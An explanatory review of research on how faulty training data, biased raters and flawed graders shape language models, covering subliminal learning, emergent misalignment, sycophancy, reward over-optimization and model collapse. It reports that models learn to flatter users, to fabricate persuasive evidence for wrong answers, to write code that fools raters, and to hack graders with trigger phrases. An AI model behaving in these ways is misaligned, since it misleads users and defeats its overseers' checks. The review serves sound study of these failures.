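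Training on numbers can affect how a model handles images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students from Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images, on 100,000 number sequences per teacher. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards those of pictures showing the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between the representations of pictures of the trait and those of pictures of similar things.

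They then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. A cat student raised the share of pictures showing a cat by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colours and art styles hardly changed.

The students often learned the subject of the teacher's prompt but not the attitude towards it. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. In another test, students of teachers that hated crimson rarely called it their favourite colour, so attitudes sometimes transfer too. These experiments mostly concern preferences, and a factual mistake, such as a wrong date, may not spread in the same way.

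### From bad code to harmful advice

Emergent misalignment starts from visibly faulty data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

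In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The effect therefore depended on both the faulty code and the context in which the assistant supplied it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, they made 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the trained models with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick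 ways to make money.

Wrong answers in all eight fields caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. Bayesian updating gives a simplified picture of this process. Suppose a model initially gives a helpful character a weight of 99% and a malicious one 1%, and that the helpful character gives bad advice 1% of the time and the malicious one 90%. One piece of bad advice raises the malicious character's weight to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. Insecure code would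 be little evidence of malice if the user had asked for it, because a helpful character would supply it too.

Experiments on the models' activations support this account. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad data strengthened an activation pattern associated with morally questionable characters. Amplifying this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking such a pattern during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment from spreading. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs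 of the effect.

### How much bad data is enough

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. The internal pattern became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, a level at which their test questions revealed no misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues show that such thresholds depend heavily on how researchers test the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data, and some misalignment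 appeared even with 5% insecure code.

The same pattern appeared with recipes. GPT-4o trained on 80% normal recipes and 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The normal recipes had taught the model to behave well in most contexts, but it still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the faulty data.

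The variety of the bad data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthened the effect, though it tested only one model. This could be because a model can fit bad fish recipes with a narrow rule about fish, whereas bad answers on many topics are easier to fit with a general rule. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested bad advice on finance, medicine and sport. The rate of misalignment depended much more on the subject than on whether the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations.

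### Reversing the effect

A small amount of good data can remove most of the visible misalignment. When Wang and colleagues took a model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice did not mention code. After longer training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another field had mostly suppressed the spread without correcting the original fault.

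Other experiments suggest that such repairs may be less complete than they appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which its answers to standard questions were almost never misaligned. Adding the Python instruction raised the rate to 0.41%, which is still low but about ten times higher. *An Emergent Mirage* also found at first that a few good examples removed the misalignment, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. An irrelevant difference between datasets can therefore make a repair look easier than it is, though this does not refute Wang and colleagues' result, which used different data.

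### Evidence outside constructed experiments

Most demonstrations of both effects use data designed for the purpose. In the number experiments, researchers explicitly tell the teacher to favour something. In most of the misalignment experiments, a large share of the answers are deliberately bad, usually written by a model. Ordinary training data are more varied and contain many reliable examples that could counteract the bad ones.

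Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. Broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In another experiment, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in the case closest to everyday practice, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed emergent misalignment in a production reinforcement learning setting.

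A misalignment rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that errors in the training data caused it. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on unusual but harmless preferences about either aesthetics or bodily waste. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code. Harmless data may therefore cause the same effect, or the test may count some merely strange answers as misaligned.

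### What filtering by content can remove

Filtering can help against emergent misalignment because a checker can find and remove the insecure code or wrong medical advice that causes it. Models trained only on the correct versions did not become misaligned. But subtly wrong answers, which are the hardest to find, did slightly more harm than obvious ones. A filter that removes most bad examples may also leave enough for the behaviour to persist in similar contexts, as it did in mixtures with 5% insecure code.

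Subliminal learning is harder to prevent this way. The standard experiment already uses a strict filter that lets only numbers through to the student, and those numbers can't be checked for accuracy because a random list has no correct continuation. Checking accuracy may not help with code or worked solutions either, since a correct solution can still carry traces of the teacher's trait.

Hu and colleagues developed a method that examines the dataset as a whole, searching for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write it. In experiments with four animals, the prompts it found named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 cases, even though every example had passed the filter. The method also worked when the dataset was mixed with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when researchers had created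 the teacher's trait with a steering vector instead of a prompt.

Developers can also reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. This would have prevented transfer in most of the number experiments, but Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that it is less reliable when the teacher's data cover many subjects. It also does not protect against emergent misalignment, which can occur whether or not the source of the bad answers shares the student's base model.

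## What do the mistakes of raters and graders do to a model trained on their judgements?

Raters and graders judge a model's own answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate. The model learns only which answers earn approval. A mistake therefore does harm when it rewards a wrong answer more than a right one.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model turns raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores. It is typically a language model that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula links the numbers to the choices:

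P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The training penalty is again −log P, where P is now the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If many raters compare the same two answers and 90% of them choose A, the penalty is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 2.2.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer: whether it is right, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and the score the reward model gives it, which is the only one that training directly raises.

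### Random flips

Suppose a share p of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, but a rater presses the wrong button with probability e. The data show a choice of A when a rater prefers A and makes no slip, or prefers B and slips:

observed share = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p

When e is 0.25, a true preference of 0.90 appears as 0.70. The table shows how the reward differences from the Bradley–Terry formula change.

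| True preference for A | Observed preference | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward in every row, as it does for any flip rate below one half, but the reward model needs more data to find the right order. When e is 0.25, the observed preference is only half as far from 50% as the true one, so telling the two answers in a close pair apart takes about four times as many comparisons.

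Random flips also distort the size of the rewards, and more data doesn't correct this. Large differences in reward shrink more than small ones, and at this flip rate no difference can exceed 1.10, even if every careful rater agrees. Suppose an answer has a serious fault that 99% of raters would reject, and the reward model adds up an answer's merits. Without flips, about 11 small merits, each worth a 60% preference, would be needed to make up for the fault, compared with only about five with flips.

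Smaller differences in reward also give the reward less influence relative to other parts of training. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a model trained on shrunken rewards changes less. Estimating each rater's flip rate can help undo the shrinkage.

### Preferences for flattery and length

A bias that many raters share affects the reward model differently, because collecting more comparisons establishes it more firmly. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give flattery a bonus of 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the preference runs from about 50% to 70%, so the bias could be mistaken for chance. With 10,000, the interval runs from 59% to 61%, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

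This bonus for flattery matters most on difficult questions. If raters choose the right answer over a wrong one 57% of the time, correctness adds only 0.28 to the reward. A flattering wrong answer then gets a higher reward than a plain right one, even though raters value both accuracy and flattery.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bias in real comparisons. They define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. All five AI assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, behaved this way. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

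Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to see whether raters encouraged this behaviour. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

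Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer the raters chose, though not always the strongest. The raters also favoured truthful answers. Their bias towards agreement was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated each one as fact. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

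Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder. They probably could not tell which answer was true, since they were not allowed to look anything up. A wish to be flattered cannot explain their choices, because they did not hold the misconceptions. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

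*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of comparisons and considered whether the user's claim was valid. The answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a correct user is not a mistake, so studies that count all agreement as flattery overstate the problem.

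Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model learned from users' votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

Methods designed for random flips may not help against such biases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of learning from preferences in which errors that depended on features of the options seriously weakened a leading noise-resistant method in some settings, where a method without explicit correction often did better. A larger reward model may not fix the problem either, since Burns and colleagues' student models usually closed only about 10% of the gap in reward modelling.

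### Over-optimization

A small error in a reward model can have a large effect because training searches for answers with high rewards. An answer may get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search finds more answers of both kinds. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward keeps rising but the answers get worse.

The simplest search is best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, giving it a reward of 10 when its true quality is −3.

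| Answers generated (N) | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

The search helps at first, although even then about half of the rise in reward comes from random errors that favour the chosen answer. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of the overrated kind, in which case the program chooses it. A test of the reward model on a few hundred typical answers could easily have missed the problem.

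Reinforcement learning can amplify a grader's mistakes more than best-of-N sampling does, because once an overrated answer turns up, training makes similar answers more common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. In another experiment, a small model's results on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained with such scores as its reward.

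Optimizing harder against a reward model can make some faults less common. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an ordinary model, a method called best-of-N sampling, two forms of sycophancy became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two forms became more common, including one that best-of-N sampling had reduced. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the raters' judgements used in that stage can't be its only cause.

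### Models that become more convincing

Over-optimization is easiest to correct when people can recognise the overrated answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to find. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. For each task, they asked people to judge 250 answers from before and after training.

In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. One reward model was trained on careful judgements of such arguments, and another on comparisons of chatbots' answers by users of the website Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. To imitate how raters check code, the training reward depended on whether the program passed the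 two easiest tests for each problem.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

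Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model's training, and for programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward, so they had not become careless.

After training, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty ones often passed raters' tests that it had never seen. One faulty program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed a rater's first test.

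In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. The models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models were small by current standards and the raters had little time, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. However, if training has made a model's errors more persuasive, those errors can also distort any new ratings that developers collect to check it.

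### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bias in user feedback can get past a developer's checks, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

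This can happen even if the main signal stays accurate. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on user ratings. Training on the main signal alone discourages flattery. But if each signal gets half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher overall, and training encourages flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same weaknesses. The new model appeared popular in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial measured approval, which the new reward had helped to raise. Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive.

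OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels at the time, but the harm from bad advice may appear much later.

### Graders that make random errors

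For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with an automatic grader that passes or fails each answer. Let p be the chance that the model gives a right answer, FP the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and FN the share of right answers that it fails. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. The expected reward is then

(1 − FN)·p + FP·(1 − p) = FP + (1 − FP − FN)·p

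If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a model that answers correctly with probability p has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected reward ranges from 0.2 for a model that is always wrong to 0.7 for one that is always right. Improving from 40% to 60% right raises it from 0.4 to 0.5, half as much as with a perfect grader, but giving more right answers is still the best way to earn more reward.

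*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies the factor 1 − FP − FN, which statisticians call Youden's J, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive.

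Subtracting the average cancels the constant FP, so only J determines the direction of learning. In the theory, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and falls towards zero when J is negative. In experiments on writing Python programs with deliberately added errors, the direction also changed at J = 0.

The errors also affect the speed of learning. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is

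J / √(q·(1 − q))

where q is the grader's pass rate. With FP at 0.2 and FN at 0.3, this is half the value for a perfect grader when the model is right 40% of the time. When it is right 90% of the time, it is less than a third, so random errors slow the last improvements most.

At the same J, false passes can do more harm than false fails. Gupta and Joshi found that when J was 0.3, a programming model scored 16.0 if most errors were false fails and 14.6 if most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula suggests one reason. If the model is right only 10% of the time, right answers have an advantage of 0.89 when FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.6, but 0.62 when the rates are swapped. The advantage is smaller because false passes among the many wrong answers add a lot of random variation to the rewards.

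In some experiments, models tolerated a surprising number of random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which J alone would not predict. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

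In real training, unlike in the theory, a delay can become a lasting loss. Computing budgets are limited, so a model that learns more slowly may never catch up. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also stop progress at a level that depends on J.

Errors in rewards may also damage abilities outside the training task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), errors in grading mathematics also affected performance on science questions. Gupta and Joshi report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's science score dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 without correction for the errors. The faulty grader had never judged the science questions, so this resembles contamination.

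### How often graders are wrong

Gupta and Joshi's survey contains measured error rates for several kinds of grader. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Grader and material | False passes | False fails | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
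| Weak language model applying medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

The first two rows use the same problems, but the others use different data, so the table doesn't rank the graders. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. They reject about 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where answers can be expressed in more ways. Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers.

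Software tests tend to accept faulty programs because they check only some cases. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing real software, a program that searched for gaps in the tests found a repair that passed despite being known to be wrong. By contrast, in one set of tests written by language models, 61.9% were defective because they rejected the correct repair.

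Grading errors also cluster by question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on different answers to the same question, where 0 would mean no connection. Some of this may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Clustering matters because if the grader wrongly fails every answer to a question, the answers all get an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

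A grader's error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that checked solutions without a stored answer. It rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so FP in the formula rose from 0.32 to 0.83. This resembles what happened to Wen and colleagues' raters, although the measurements did not come from reinforcement learning.

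### False passes that a model can learn to produce

The expected-reward formula can be far too optimistic if FP depends on what the model writes. Suppose a grader passes every answer containing a certain phrase, whether right or wrong, and 20% of the model's answers contain it. FP therefore starts at 0.2, as in the earlier example. Among answers without the phrase, the grader fails all the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones.

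If the model is right 40% of the time, an answer without the phrase has a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance of passing. An answer with the phrase always passes, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, FP is 1 and FN is 0, so J is zero and the grader no longer rewards right answers more than wrong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task.

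Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add decimal numbers, with a perfect grader and with deliberately flawed ones. One flawed grader passed any answer containing "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6% with the perfect grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% with the "python" grader.

The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, so the only harm was that its accuracy stopped improving early. A model that wrote "python" produced something like program code and then an invented result. Rewarding "python" also rewarded this way of answering, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

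To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from a perfect grader. In their tests, common patterns with a negative value led to collapse, and patterns with a positive value led to an early plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value usually disappeared before they could do harm.

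The grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to the model's final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues first used a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number, and the model's accuracy reached a plateau. They then removed half of the accepted range, so that only errors in one direction passed. The new grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

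False fails are usually less dangerous. In an extreme test with two models, the grader rejected every answer it identified as English, so at first it failed almost all right answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because a pass still required a right answer. But if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model cannot get around the error and learns nothing in that subject.

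These flaws were artificial, but flaws in real graders can have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained with a language model as its judge until 94% of its outputs were the same stock phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed. Since the flaw affected only some runs, one successful run doesn't show that a grader is safe.

Naturally occurring false passes don't always become more common during training, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied gaps that already existed in software tests. They report that these gaps raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. This may be because a trick that exploits a gap in one problem's tests doesn't work on other problems.

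A model can also pick up reward hacking from a teacher. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to exploit the grader within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without such examples also learned to exploit the grader, but their true performance only stopped improving. The samples are too small to establish how much the examples raised the risk, but the examples may have made the grader's flaw easier to find.

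### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Yet a model should learn nothing from rewards assigned by coin toss, because FP and FN are both 0.5 and J is therefore zero. An earlier version of the paper's abstract also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format.

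Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping limits how far an update can change a token's probability relative to its earlier value, typically to 20% in either direction. A token at 90% cannot rise by 20% without passing 100%, so the upper limit never blocks an increase, while the lower limit can block a decrease. A token at 1% can easily reach the upper limit. Random increases and decreases therefore no longer cancel out, and they tend to strengthen what the model already does often.

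Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing program code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, presumably because they had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

Other researchers questioned whether the gains reflected better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that questions from popular tests had leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining text. According to Gupta and Joshi, its main evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to memorised shortcuts.

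Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the models before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. If a test rejects a model's usual answer format, training can raise the score just by changing the format. The 13.8-point gain from a format reward is consistent with this, but it doesn't explain why random rewards did better.

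Memorisation may not be the whole explanation either. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards made models more confident, but greater confidence alone was not enough to improve accuracy. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model, and are more likely to improve it, because most of its answers are right. This mechanism could work even without leaked questions.

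*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested whether this could be enough. It trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The results differed. The number of right answers that happened to be rewarded was the same for both versions, so the difference must come from their earlier training. Prompts made of random tokens, with no sign of a task, produced little improvement.

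The cause of the gains is still disputed, but none of these explanations requires random rewards to teach the model any mathematics. The rewards may only make an existing ability or a memorised answer appear more often. That possibility also weakens some of the evidence that models tolerate noisy graders. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The model that reached 72.0% with 40% of its rewards reversed was a Qwen2.5 model tested on MATH-500, so part of its gain may have depended little on the grader's judgements.

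## Do errors grow when models are trained on the outputs of earlier models?

A model that has learned mistakes from a teacher, raters or a grader may later write training data for other models. Those models can inherit its mistakes, add new ones and pass them all on. This can lead to a decline that researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

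### How each generation loses information

Shumailov and colleagues describe three sources of error. Statistical error arises because each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, which may leave out rare cases by chance. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Without the other two errors, this one would occur only once, because the next model can reproduce a single bell curve exactly. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best weights even with unlimited data.

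Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 numbers from that one, and so on. Maximum likelihood picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 numbers, each round keeps on average 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 of the variance, so after 100 rounds the average is

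0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the original variance. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. The mean also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Larger samples slow the process down. With 10,000 numbers per round, 100 rounds would keep 99% of the variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, making the fitted variance right on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually, because random changes multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 99% of the starting value.

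Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A topic that makes up one in 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it, and neither can the model's successors. If the topic survives, its share drifts up and down until it either vanishes or displaces everything else. The chance that it displaces everything else equals its original share, 0.1%.

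### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of encyclopaedia text. They gave the model each passage of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and had it write another in the same way. They ran each experiment five times.

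They measured performance by perplexity on the original test text. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations trained without any real data lost some of this gain, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Those trained with a random 10% of the real data in every generation lost only a little. However, the models with real data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the real data.

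Later models generated more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. They also generated some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help. It made the models write less probable text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

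The experiment probably exaggerates the loss of variety in one respect, because the models generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so it favours common text in every generation. The setting was mild in another respect, because every generation of models continued passages of real text.

### How trusted data limit the error

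A simple formula shows how much difference some real data can make. Let e₀ be the error rate of a trusted source and e(t) the error rate of generation t. Each new model takes a share g of its training data from the previous model and the remaining 1 − g from the trusted source. It copies the errors in its data and adds new ones at a rate d:

e(t+1) = (1 − g)·e₀ + g·e(t) + d

The error stops growing when e(t+1) equals e(t), which happens at

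e₀ + d/(1 − g)

If the trusted source is wrong 5% of the time, each generation adds 1 percentage point of error, and 90% of the data are synthetic, the error rate settles at 0.05 + 0.01/0.1 = 15%. If all the data are synthetic, the formula has the error rate growing by 1 point per generation without limit, although a real error rate cannot exceed 100%.

| Generation | Half synthetic | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
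|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 11.5% | 15% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 14.9% | 55% |
| Long run | 7.0% | 15.0% | no limit |

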